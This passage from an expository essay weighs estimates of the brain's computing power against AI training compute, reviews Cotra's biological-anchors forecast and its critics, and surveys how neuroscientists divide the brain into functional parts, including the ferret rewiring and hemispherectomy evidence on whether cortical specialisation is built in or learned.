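It is less clear how much this should raise the estimate for the whole brain. Carlsmith notes that a network of this kind for every neuron could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^10 for each neuron, which is ten thousand times the most he allows. But Beniaguev and colleagues stress that the network's size is only an upper limit on the neuron's complexity, because there might be a much smaller network that does the job and that their training didn't find. The "five to eight layers" are the depth that worked among the designs they tried. They can't be a strict requirement, since the universal approximation theorem means that one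 sufficiently wide layer would do.

Later work suggests that the limit was loose. In a paper presented in 2024, Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed an artificial neuron with slowly fading internal memories. It matched the same simulated cell with fewer than ten thousand trainable numbers, while the earlier network had millions. At two FLOP per number per millisecond, a brain's worth of these neurons would need about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is above Carlsmith's main range but 500 times less than 10^21.

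The estimate could also be too low. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that the work compares one model with another. Real neurons could have complications that the simulation leaves out.

Other evidence of computation in dendrites doesn't necessarily raise the estimate by much. In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues found that some dendrites in the human cortex respond most strongly to moderate input and less to strong input. In principle, this lets one neuron respond to either of two signals alone but not to both together, which takes two or three standard artificial units. If each neuron has fifty branches, and each branch acts as a unit that updates a thousand times a second using ten FLOP per update, the brain's total is 5 × 10^16 FLOP per second, still within Carlsmith's range.

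The brain also contains glial cells, which support and regulate neurons and are about as numerous. Some, called astrocytes, respond to activity at synapses and release chemicals that affect it. Carlsmith accepts that such signals may matter to how well the brain works, but he doubts that they add much to the computing power required, because compared with spikes they tend to be slower, less precisely aimed, less common or less clearly relevant to tasks. A rough calculation supports his view. If glial cells tracked every synapse separately and updated once a second, using one FLOP per synapse, they would add 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

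### From a running cost to a training cost

All the figures so far are for running a system that already works. Training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as many.

One way to get a training budget from the brain is to treat growing up as the training run. A person reaches a billion seconds at about age 32. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain has by then performed the equivalent of

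10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

With Carlsmith's full range, the total is from 10^22 to 10^26. The table compares the central figure with some well-known training runs. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The others follow from details the developers published.

| Model | Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes, at 10^24 each |
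|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Training runs passed the central figure by 2022, and Grok 4 passed even the higher figure based on 10^17 FLOP/s. If each neuron needed 10^10 FLOP/s, a lifetime of brain computation would total 10^30 FLOP, and no training run would be close.

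### Moravec and Kurzweil

The earliest forecasts ignored training and predicted only when computers would be as fast as a brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec multiplied his retina estimate by about 10,000 to get 10^13 operations a second for the whole brain. He then extended a graph of computer speeds and expected a supercomputer to match the brain by around 2010.

His hardware forecast was fairly accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique written as invented conversations with forecasters, says he almost got it right and dates the milestone to 2008. Japan's Earth Simulator had reached it earlier, running at more than 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002. But by the end of 2010, no machine could think like a person.

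The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020. His rate of 200 a second is at least 200 times the average firing rate that Carlsmith uses, though he assumed far fewer connections than Carlsmith. In 2020, a $1,000 graphics card reached around 10^14 FLOP/s at low precision, about 200 times slower than he predicted. Kurzweil is better known for forecasting that by 2029, a date still ahead, a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human.

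Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec thought that computing speed alone would be enough. As Carlsmith points out, Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software, and Moravec argued that computing power determined the pace of AI progress under the conditions of the time. But both based their forecast dates on the trend in hardware.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work in a 2020 forecast that tried to fix this by estimating how much computing power training would take. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That isn't the same as AGI, although discussions of her report often equate the two.

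She began with the number of FLOP that it would take to train such a system using the methods of 2020. Since nobody knew, she took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors:

- The lifetime anchor is the calculation above, adjusted upwards because she expected machine learning to be less efficient than a brain.
- Three neural-network anchors assume a network that costs about as much to run as a brain, and estimate from past experience how many training examples a network of that size needs. They differ in how long the system must act before it finds out whether it did well, from seconds to years.
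- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every nervous system since neurons first appeared, about 10^41 FLOP. Nearly all of it took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms.

The three neural-network anchors differ in how long they assume each training example lasts. In round numbers, if a system uses 10^16 FLOP per second of operation and needs 10^14 examples, training takes 10^30 FLOP when each example lasts one second and 10^36 FLOP when each lasts a million seconds, or about twelve days. Cotra gave these three anchors a combined weight of about two-thirds, and the lifetime anchor only 5%.

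She then estimated how the requirement would fall as algorithms improved, and how much computing a developer could afford as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount overtakes the required amount. Because each anchor has its own probability, the result is a range of dates. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

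In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, to a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and had seen AI progress faster than she expected.

### What went wrong

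Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the forecast and finds that most of its parts held up. Spending on AI and the price of computing roughly followed the paths Cotra expected. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would make each FLOP about 1.3 times as effective every year, but later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 3.

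Cotra had taken her rate mainly from a study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months. She then lowered it, reasoning that progress would be faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than towards transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, such as the classifier task. She had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

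A simplified calculation shows how much the error matters. Suppose the requirement is 10^12 times the computing used in the largest training run, and the physical computing used in training grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, as Epoch's data suggest. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, effective computing grows by a factor of 4.7 a year and the gap takes about 18 years to close. If they improve by a factor of 3 a year, it takes less than 12. Cotra's own model projected slower growth, since budgets can't keep growing at the same rate for decades.

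By comparison, the figure for the brain has little effect on the forecast date. At the recent growth rate, a requirement a hundred times larger delays the date by about two years. The fictional Moravec in Yudkowsky's dialogue defends his forecast the same way, saying that a tenfold error in each of two numbers would move his date by only about seven years. This defence covers errors in the inputs, but it fails if the brain's computing power has little to do with how much an AI needs.

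That possibility is Yudkowsky's main objection. He says the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about intelligence, and how much computing it takes to build AGI with a given level of knowledge. The available computing can be graphed, but almost nothing is known about the amount required, and he argues that this alone makes the prediction unreliable. He doesn't think the brain's own usage tells us the amount, because engineers won't build AGI the way evolution built brains. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do more efficiently in sequence. He also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete before the predicted date.

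One reply is that the method gives a latest date for AGI. If training at enormous scale with known methods would work by some year, AGI should arrive by then, and a better idea could only bring it forward. That is a reasonable use of the numbers, but such a date belongs near the late end of a forecast, and Cotra's readers mostly remembered her median estimate.

In the forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky accuses the organisation of spreading timelines that were too long. One commenter replied that biological anchors are a flawed way to predict AGI but better than all the others. The commenter had doubts about the assumption that human inventions trail their natural counterparts by a similar margin in different fields, for which the published support was one eight-page document.

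Cotra relied on comparisons of this kind to estimate how far machine learning lagged behind the brain. In a comment that Alexander reposted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that she had included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. From these comparisons, she estimated that machines were about 300 times behind, give or take a factor of ten. Most of the comparisons had nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have produced nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. This is more damaging than the wrong growth rate, because a model in which algorithms steadily improve needs a starting point that reflects how good they are now, and hers mostly didn't.

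Writing in February 2026, Alexander gives both Cotra and Yudkowsky some credit. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced deep learning, and progress has been fairly smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. The closest thing to a paradigm shift came in 2024, when developers began to get better answers by letting models compute for longer before replying. Alexander thinks this change was too small to count, though it gave developers a way to improve models that Cotra's calculation of training costs left out. But he thinks Yudkowsky was broadly right to argue that AGI would come before 2050, whether deep learning succeeded quickly or something else replaced it.

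They also disagree about the cause of the error. The commenter on Yudkowsky's post says the original model was wrong mainly because it left out the help that AI would give to AI research. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, added that effect in 2023, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander replies that such help had barely begun to have an effect, so it can't explain why progress was already ahead of the forecast. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

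Alexander notes that this matches the current mood, but that agreement doesn't test the forecasts, which can't be compared with the actual date of AGI yet. So far, it is clear that Cotra badly underestimated one input and that correcting it moves the answer by more than a decade. This doesn't show that the anchors were in the right place. Alexander says the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, leaving an average close to the most plausible one, and he isn't sure whether that was good method or luck.

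### Passing a lifetime's worth of computing

Developers have used hundreds of times the central lifetime figure on a single training run, yet in 2026 Alexander still described AGI as not yet invented. In the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, AGI arrives once a training run uses as much computing as a person's brain does while growing up. That was wrong for the methods developers actually used, unless the brain does far more than 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra had given even her adjusted version little weight.

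One reason is that a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, and the lifetime total of 10^24 omits that search. The evolution anchor includes it, but probably overstates the computation needed enormously, since engineers don't have to repeat evolution's failures.

Current networks also learn much less from each example than people do. One example is Llama 3.1, whose details Meta published. The model has 405 billion weights, and uses each of them in one multiplication and one addition for every token, or fragment of a word, that it reads or writes. Running it at ten tokens a second therefore takes about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Training it was still expensive because it read more than 15 trillion tokens, while a person has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words by the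 age of twenty.

None of this shows that 10^15 FLOP/s is too little to do what a brain does. Carlsmith's claim assumed the right software, and training runs test only the software that current methods find. If he is roughly right, though, a shortage of FLOP/s no longer explains what today's systems can't do. The explanation must lie in their algorithms, training data, memory or the way their parts fit together.

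## How many functional parts does the brain have?

Counts of the brain's parts range from seven to more than 5,000. Researchers draw the borders by different rules, and no rule is right for every purpose. Anyone who compares AI with the brain part by part has to choose a rule, and that choice largely determines how many gaps they can find.

### Drawing the borders

The oldest map still in common use dates from 1909. The German neurologist Korbinian Brodmann stained thin slices of brain tissue, examined them under a microscope, and divided the cortex into about 50 areas based on where the layout of the cells changed. In the primary visual cortex, for example, one layer is unusually thick and full of small cells. Later researchers have tried dividing the cortex by other properties of the tissue. *Parcellation of the Human Cerebral Cortex Based on Molecular Targets* uses the distribution of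 molecules that handle the chemical messenger serotonin.

Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016), in *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, combined four kinds of data from brain scans of 210 healthy young adults:

- the thickness of the cortex
- its content of myelin, the fatty insulation around axons
- its activity during seven tasks
- its activity at rest, which shows which places rise and fall together

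An algorithm searched for sharp changes in these measurements across the surface of the cortex. Two neuroanatomists then checked the candidate borders and, in nearly all cases, accepted one only where at least two independent measurements changed in the same place. They identified 180 areas in each hemisphere, 97 of them new. One of the 180, called 55b, is a small patch of the frontal lobe between two areas involved in eye movement. It has less myelin than those areas and becomes active when people listen to stories.

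To find the same areas in other people, Glasser and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each area's combination of measurements. In 210 new people, it detected 96.6% of the areas overall and the hardest area in 73% of people. Detecting an area is easier than placing its borders. When the same person was scanned twice, the two maps typically had an overlap score of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. The layout also differs between people. In the left hemisphere, area 55b was in its usual position in 89% of people, higher up in 4%, and in two pieces in 6%.

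Glasser and colleagues consider 180 a likely lower bound, since some of their areas probably contain several that the scans couldn't separate. The count also depends on how an area is defined. For example, the strip of cortex that handles touch and movement has five visible sections for different parts of the body, but the team treats these sections as "subareas" and leaves them out of the count.

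Another approach groups places in the brain by whether they are active together, regardless of their tissue. Yeo, Krienen and colleagues (2011) did this in *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, using scans of 1,000 people at rest. Their clustering algorithm requires the number of groups as an input, and they published maps with 7 and 17. The map with seven has one network for vision, one for touch and movement, two for attention, one for control, a "limbic" network related to emotion, and the default network, which is most active when the mind wanders. Many of these networks consist of separate patches, such as the default network, which has parts in the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes.

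Averaging brain scans over many people can hide finer divisions. Braga and Buckner (2017), in *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*, scanned four people 24 times each and found that the default network was two networks lying side by side in at least eight zones of the cortex. Only one of them was coupled to the hippocampus.

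Researchers often choose the number of parts that suits their analysis. *Optimizing network neuroscience computation of individual differences in human spontaneous brain activity* describes an atlas with ten versions, from 100 to 1,000 parcels. *Heritability and cross-species comparisons of human cortical functional organization asymmetry* repeats an analysis of the 180-area map with an atlas of only 34 parcels per hemisphere, to check that the results are reliable.

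The largest counts come from sorting individual cells by which genes they use. *Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain* (Siegel, 2023) describes an atlas of more than 5,300 cell types, based on 32 million cells. In the same year, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published a human atlas with 461 clusters of cells, divided into 3,313 subclusters.

| Map | Criterion | Number | What one "part" is |
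|---|---|---|---|
| Brodmann, 1909 | Layout of cells | About 50 areas per hemisphere | A patch of cortex with a similar layout throughout |
| Glasser and colleagues | Sharp changes in at least two kinds of scan data | 180 areas per hemisphere | A patch of cortex that differs from its neighbours in several ways |
| Yeo and colleagues | Activity that rises and falls together at rest | 7 or 17 networks | A set of patches, often far apart |
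| Mouse atlas described by Siegel | Genes in use | More than 5,300 types | A kind of cell, which may occur in several regions |

### Where the neurons are

The first three maps in the table cover only the cortex, which contains a minority of the brain's neurons. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved tissue from four human brains and counted the cell nuclei. They estimated 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, 69 billion in the cerebellum and less than 1 billion everywhere else. Given Goriely's wider range for the total, these figures are uncertain too, but the cerebellum has far more neurons than the cortex. With 16 billion cortical neurons, the 360 areas on Glasser's map average about 45 million each.

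*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of cell types there. Deep structures such as the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature, have the greatest variety of neurons. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons, but they mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations.

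Chen and Macosko describe both patterns as power laws, in which the number of types is proportional to N^a, where N is the number of neurons. They put a below 1 for what they call the learning subsystem (the cortex, cerebellum, hippocampus and striatum) and above 1 for the steering subsystem (the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum). To use made-up exponents, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types if a were 0.5, but 1,000 times as many if a were 1.5. This division puts two parts of the basal ganglia, the striatum and the pallidum, in different subsystems.

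They suggest that learning regions can grow by copying a general-purpose circuit, while the steering regions need a special circuit for each built-in behaviour. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and at the right moment between breaths. This explanation is plausible, but the preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and two cells with different gene activity may still do the same job. The pattern probably extends beyond mice, since Siletti and colleagues also found high diversity in the human midbrain and hindbrain.

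This makes the usual proportions of a region-to-AI map look odd. Thompson's chart gave the brainstem one entry, the same as each lobe of the cortex. If each cell type had its own job, the brainstem would need one of the longest lists of entries.

### How researchers assign a function

The border of a brain region doesn't show what the region does. Researchers mostly learn that by studying damage, taking scans, recording from neurons and stimulating them, and each method supports a different conclusion.

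Brain damage (a lesion) can show that a region is necessary for a task. In 1861, Paul Broca described a patient who could understand speech but say little except "tan", and whose left frontal lobe turned out to be damaged. One such case is weak evidence, because a damaged brain may fail at whichever task is hardest. Stronger evidence comes from a double dissociation, in which damage to one place impairs task A but not task B, while damage to another place does the reverse. Even then, the damage from a stroke rarely matches the borders of a region. It may include fibres that only pass through, and other regions may take over some of the lost function.

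Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. It can show that a region is more active in one task than in another, but not that the region is necessary for the task. Inferring the task from the activity is even riskier. Suppose 10 of 100 experiments involve language, and a region is active in 80% of those and 30% of the others. The region will be active in 8 language experiments and 27 others, so an experiment in which it is active has only a 23% chance of involving language.

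Electrodes can record single neurons with millisecond precision. The recordings show what information is present and when it arrives, but the brain may not use that information for the behaviour in question. Researchers have sometimes silenced regions with decision-related activity and seen little change in an animal's decisions.

Electrical stimulation is a more direct test of causation. If applying a current to a region changes what a person sees or does, activity there can influence perception or behaviour. But the current can also travel along axons, so the effect may arise somewhere else.

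### The strong case: faces

All four methods support specialisation for faces. In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun used fMRI to look for brain areas that responded more to faces than to common objects. In 12 of 15 people, they found one in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the temporal lobe. It's now called the fusiform face area. They then tested other explanations on smaller groups. The area responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands, and it still responded more to faces than to hands when people had to do the same matching task with both.

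Monkeys have similar patches. In 2006, Doris Tsao and colleagues used fMRI to find one and then recorded from its neurons. Of the cells that responded to pictures, 97% were selective for faces. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues used electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment to stimulate a patient's face area. The patient said the face in front of him seemed to turn into somebody else's, while objects changed much less.

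Some people with damage on the underside of the temporal lobe can't recognise faces but can still recognise most objects. In 1997, Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man who struggled with objects and written words but recognised faces normally. This pattern, called a double dissociation, means that recognising faces can't just be a harder form of recognising objects.

Even this area's exact function is disputed. In 2000, Isabel Gauthier and colleagues reported that it responded more to birds in bird experts and more to cars in car experts, and argued that it distinguishes similar things that a person knows well. It also works with several other face-selective patches, and most injuries that impair face recognition extend beyond any one of them. In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues found that they could tell which category of object a person was viewing from the pattern of activity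 in this part of the cortex, even in places that responded most strongly to another category.

### Recording almost everywhere

Studies that record only from the few regions thought likely to carry a signal can't show whether it also exists elsewhere. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of neuroscience laboratories that share methods and data, tried to avoid this problem by recording across most of the mouse brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings by 12 laboratories from 139 mice and 279 brain areas. It reports 621,733 neurons, but many of those units mix signals from several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons.

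A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. Correct turns earned water, and mistakes brought a burst of noise and a short wait. The pattern varied in contrast and was sometimes invisible. It appeared more often on one side for a stretch of trials, then switched without warning to appearing more often on the other. A mouse therefore had to combine what it saw with what it expected. The mice chose correctly on 81% of trials overall, and on 59% of trials in which the pattern was invisible.

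The visual signal was fairly concentrated. It reached the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42, then appeared in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain at around 100 to 120. In an analysis that held the animal's choice and other variables constant, only 0.5% of all neurons distinguished a pattern on the left from one on the right. Even in the visual cortex, the share was at most about 10%, perhaps because many neurons there respond to other parts of the screen.

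More regions carried information about the upcoming choice than about the stimulus, and some of the strongest choice signals were in the hindbrain, midbrain and thalamus. Neurons across most of the brain responded to the reward, and activity related to an upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere.

These results are consistent with the existence of a specialised face area. A region can be specialised for one thing and still receive signals about many others, and a signal's presence doesn't show that the task needs it. But the results make it unsafe to call a region "the decision area" just because researchers found decision signals there.

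Differences in human intelligence are also linked to connections across the brain. Kirsten Hilger's group predicted the intelligence scores of 806 adults from how strongly activity in different brain areas was correlated. Various combinations of connections from across the brain worked, and no single set was essential. In 2026, Aron Barbey's group reported similar evidence and argued that general intelligence (the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others) depends on how the whole brain network is organised. But these studies explain differences between people, so they can miss parts of the brain that everyone needs. Everyone tested has a working brainstem, for example, so it might not predict their scores even though none of them could think without it.

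### Testing the methods on a computer chip

Neuroscientists can't check most of these conclusions, because nobody knows the right answer for the brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried neuroscience's methods on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. An earlier project had photographed the chip and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. A simulation built from this map could run real games.

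The "behaviours" were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played them; the chip only started each game and ran it for ten seconds. A good explanation of what the chip was doing would resemble the one in an engineering textbook. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. One instruction might make the arithmetic unit add the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip), and a later one might save the result.

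Jonas and Kording first used an algorithm to sort some of the chip's transistors into "types" by their connections, much as researchers sort neurons. Some groups had something in common, such as holding a value between steps. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did little to explain how the chip runs a program.

The researchers then lesioned the chip, disabling one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game from starting. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two of the games, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Disabling any of the rest made no difference. The transistors whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong belong to simple circuits, such as ones for addition, that Donkey Kong happened to use at the start and the other games didn't.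 The usual reasoning about lesions would wrongly classify them as Donkey Kong transistors.

Recordings of the chip's activity were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, just as some neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular features of an image. But none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show directly helped set the brightness. Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet the group as a whole was strongly coordinated, as researchers also find in neurons. Average activity in different parts of the chip had rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were a by-product of the computation.

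They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether one part's activity can be predicted better from its own past and another part's past than from its own past alone. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the current result, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. They then reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real and important, but finding them doesn't explain how the processor adds two numbers.

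Many of the chip's transistors are individually indispensable, while a brain can usually lose a neuron without visible effect. Jonas and Kording say that specialisation in a large mammal's brain far exceeds the chip's, and that removing the whole graphics chip from the console might well show roughly where graphics happen. Their experiment is therefore better evidence against assigning a function to one neuron than against locating a function in a large region. It also used poor controls, because starting Donkey Kong and starting Pitfall involve many of the same operations, whereas Kanwisher's experiments compared faces with carefully chosen alternatives. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, or if a theory had told them to look for an adding circuit.

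### What "this region does that" can mean

Calling a region a functional part for some task can mean only that the region's activity changes during the task. For movement, that's true of nearly every region of the mouse brain. It can also mean that the task fails without the region, as the game Donkey Kong fails without certain transistors. A more useful claim is that one kind of task needs the region much more than other tasks of similar difficulty do. The evidence for faces comes close to establishing this for a small part of the temporal lobe.

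The most demanding meaning is that someone can describe the region's inputs, outputs and the steps between them well enough to build a replacement. Engineers can do this for each block of the 6502 microprocessor. Jonas and Kording point out that neuroscientists generally can't do it for brain regions.

Maps that match brain regions to AI systems tend to treat each region's label as a complete description of what the region does, but the evidence usually supports only a weaker claim. A program that recognises faces performs a task for which people need their face areas. Nobody knows whether the program could replace a face area, because there is no full account of that area's inputs, outputs and other functions.

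The score also depends on which brain map is used, and neuroscience doesn't determine which one to use. If face recognition counts as one finished area in each hemisphere of Glasser's map, it completes 2 of 360 parts, or 0.6%. On Yeo's coarser map, it completes only a fraction of the visual network, which counts for a seventh of the total.

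## Is the specialisation of brain regions built in or learned?

Glasser and colleagues' map has 180 areas in each half of the cortex. If evolution gave each area its own way of computing, engineers might have to invent 180 designs to copy the brain's division of labour. But according to the cortical uniformity hypothesis, the areas all run much the same learning algorithm and differ mainly in their inputs and connections. If so, one design might be enough, and the specialised areas would form during training.

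### One algorithm, many areas

The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle made the best-known case, in 1978, that a brain region's specialisation comes from its input. In the 1950s, he had lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch and found that neurons directly below one another tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. He later proposed that the whole cortex consists of small vertical columns of neurons, and that every column does roughly the same thing to its input. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision because the thalamus sends it signals from the eyes.

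Anatomy gives this some support. Most of the cortex has six layers, with similar classes of cells and similar connections between the layers. In 1980, A. J. Rockel and colleagues counted the neurons in narrow strips through the full depth of the cortex. They found about 110 neurons per strip in nearly every area they examined, in five species from mice to humans. The exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, which had more than twice as many. Later counts found more variation.

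The size of the genome also limits how much can be built in. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so listing the targets of 600 trillion synapses would take about 2 × 10^16 bits, more than three million times what the genome holds. Genes must therefore supply general rules for wiring. Specialisation can still be built in, because a short rule can specify different wiring for different areas.

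In 2015, the software engineer Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is a "universal learning machine". It starts with a rough architecture, a simple reward system and a general learning algorithm, and learns nearly everything else. Cannell contrasted this view with evolved modularity, the view in evolutionary psychology that the mind is a collection of innate mechanisms for particular tasks. He suggested that the basal ganglia learn which cortical areas should exchange signals at each moment, combining general-purpose areas into programs for particular tasks. He saw the success of deep learning as further support for his view, and thought that simple architectures with general learning algorithms might be the only practical route to AGI.

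Sutskever drew a similar conclusion in 2023 when an interviewer asked him about brain regions, according to the transcript on *AI + the human brain*. He says the transformer can obviously get to AGI, so the useful question about a design is how much computing it needs. He calls the brain's regions deceptive evidence, for two reasons. Some children with severe epilepsy lose half of their brain to surgery and still grow into functional adults, with all the usual regions compressed into one hemisphere. When experimenters attached a ferret's optic nerve to its auditory cortex, neurons there came to resemble those in the visual cortex. He says these cases support the idea that AGI needs only "one big uniform architecture".

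A uniform cortex would show only that some single design can learn many functions, and the transformer may not be that design. Sutskever's two examples also need correcting.

### What happened to the ferrets

Mriganka Sur's group at MIT, which first reported the experiment in 1988, sent visual signals to the auditory cortex of ferrets by changing the input to the thalamus, not by attaching an optic nerve to the cortex. One day after a ferret's birth, the surgeons cut the auditory part of its thalamus off from the ears. They also destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that normally receives many axons from the eyes. Axons from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals along its normal route to the primary auditory cortex. The group raised the ferrets to adulthood before making the recordings, though Sutskever remembers them as coming after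 a few days of learning to see.

In a normal primary visual cortex, most neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neurons that prefer the same angle sit together in patches, and patches for different angles meet at points called pinwheel centres. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns to rewired ferrets and found the same kind of arrangement in their auditory cortex. Its neurons were as selective for angle as those in a normal visual cortex, but the map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in a normal visual cortex. The sideways connections between patches were more clustered than in a normal auditory cortex but less regular than in a visual one. Roe, Pallas and colleagues reported in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* that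 the rewired area also had a map of the retina in place of its usual map of sound frequency.

None of this shows that the ferrets could see with their auditory cortex, which Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested in 2000 using ferrets with only one half of the brain rewired. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the logic of the test. The ferrets learned to go one way for a light on their normal side and the other way for a sound. When the experimenters then showed them a light that only the rewired pathway could detect, the ferrets went the way they had learned for a light. Destroying the visual part of the thalamus had little effect on this response, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely abolished it.

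The ferrets could use the rewired cortex to tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but with lower acuity than normal. Georgia State University, where Pallas later ran a laboratory, reports that the area's remaining auditory function was also impaired. The auditory thalamus kept its normal arrangement of cells despite the new input, according to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*.

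In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that neuroscientists have misread this experiment and many others. They call a change "reorganisation" only if an area gets a new input, performs a computation it doesn't normally perform, and thereby supports new behaviour. The ferrets' auditory cortex did get a new input. But an animal can detect a light without neurons that respond to particular angles, so the new computation may have contributed nothing to the behaviour. Makin and Krakauer think it more likely that the primary sensory areas already share a general way of processing signals from any sense.

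This slightly understates what the experiment showed, since telling coarse stripes from fine ones takes more than detecting light. For an engineer, though, their explanation is nearly as encouraging as the one they reject. If auditory and visual cortex perform the same operations on any input, one design can serve both, as Sur's group suggested in the original paper. Makin and Krakauer doubt that this extends to the whole cortex. They say it is an open question whether the prefrontal cortex, which has a different architecture, would have responded to visual input in the same way.

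### Losing half the brain

Sutskever's other example is hemispherectomy, surgery to remove or disconnect one half of the cortex. In 2019, Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had undergone it as children. The remaining hemisphere contained the same seven networks as Yeo's map. Connections within each network were about as strong as in other people, but connections between networks were stronger. In 2022, Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested how well people recognised words and faces after the operation. The patients averaged more than 80% correct, though they did worse than people with two hemispheres. It made little difference which hemisphere they had lost.

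"Compressed" is still misleading, because each hemisphere normally has its own version of almost every region. Even language, which depends mostly on the left hemisphere in most people, activates matching areas on the right. Makin and Krakauer discuss a person born without a left temporal lobe, whose right hemisphere processes language in areas that are also active during language tasks in other people.

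Functions recover much less when the brain has no spare region for them. Each half of the visual cortex handles the opposite half of the visual field, and people who lose one half of the cortex usually remain blind in the half of the field it handled. Recovery from strokes around the time of birth is often poor. In 2009, Lars Muckli and colleagues described an exception, a girl whose right hemisphere had stopped developing before birth. Her left visual cortex contained maps of both sides of the visual field, perhaps because the loss came so early.

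### Visual cortex in blind people

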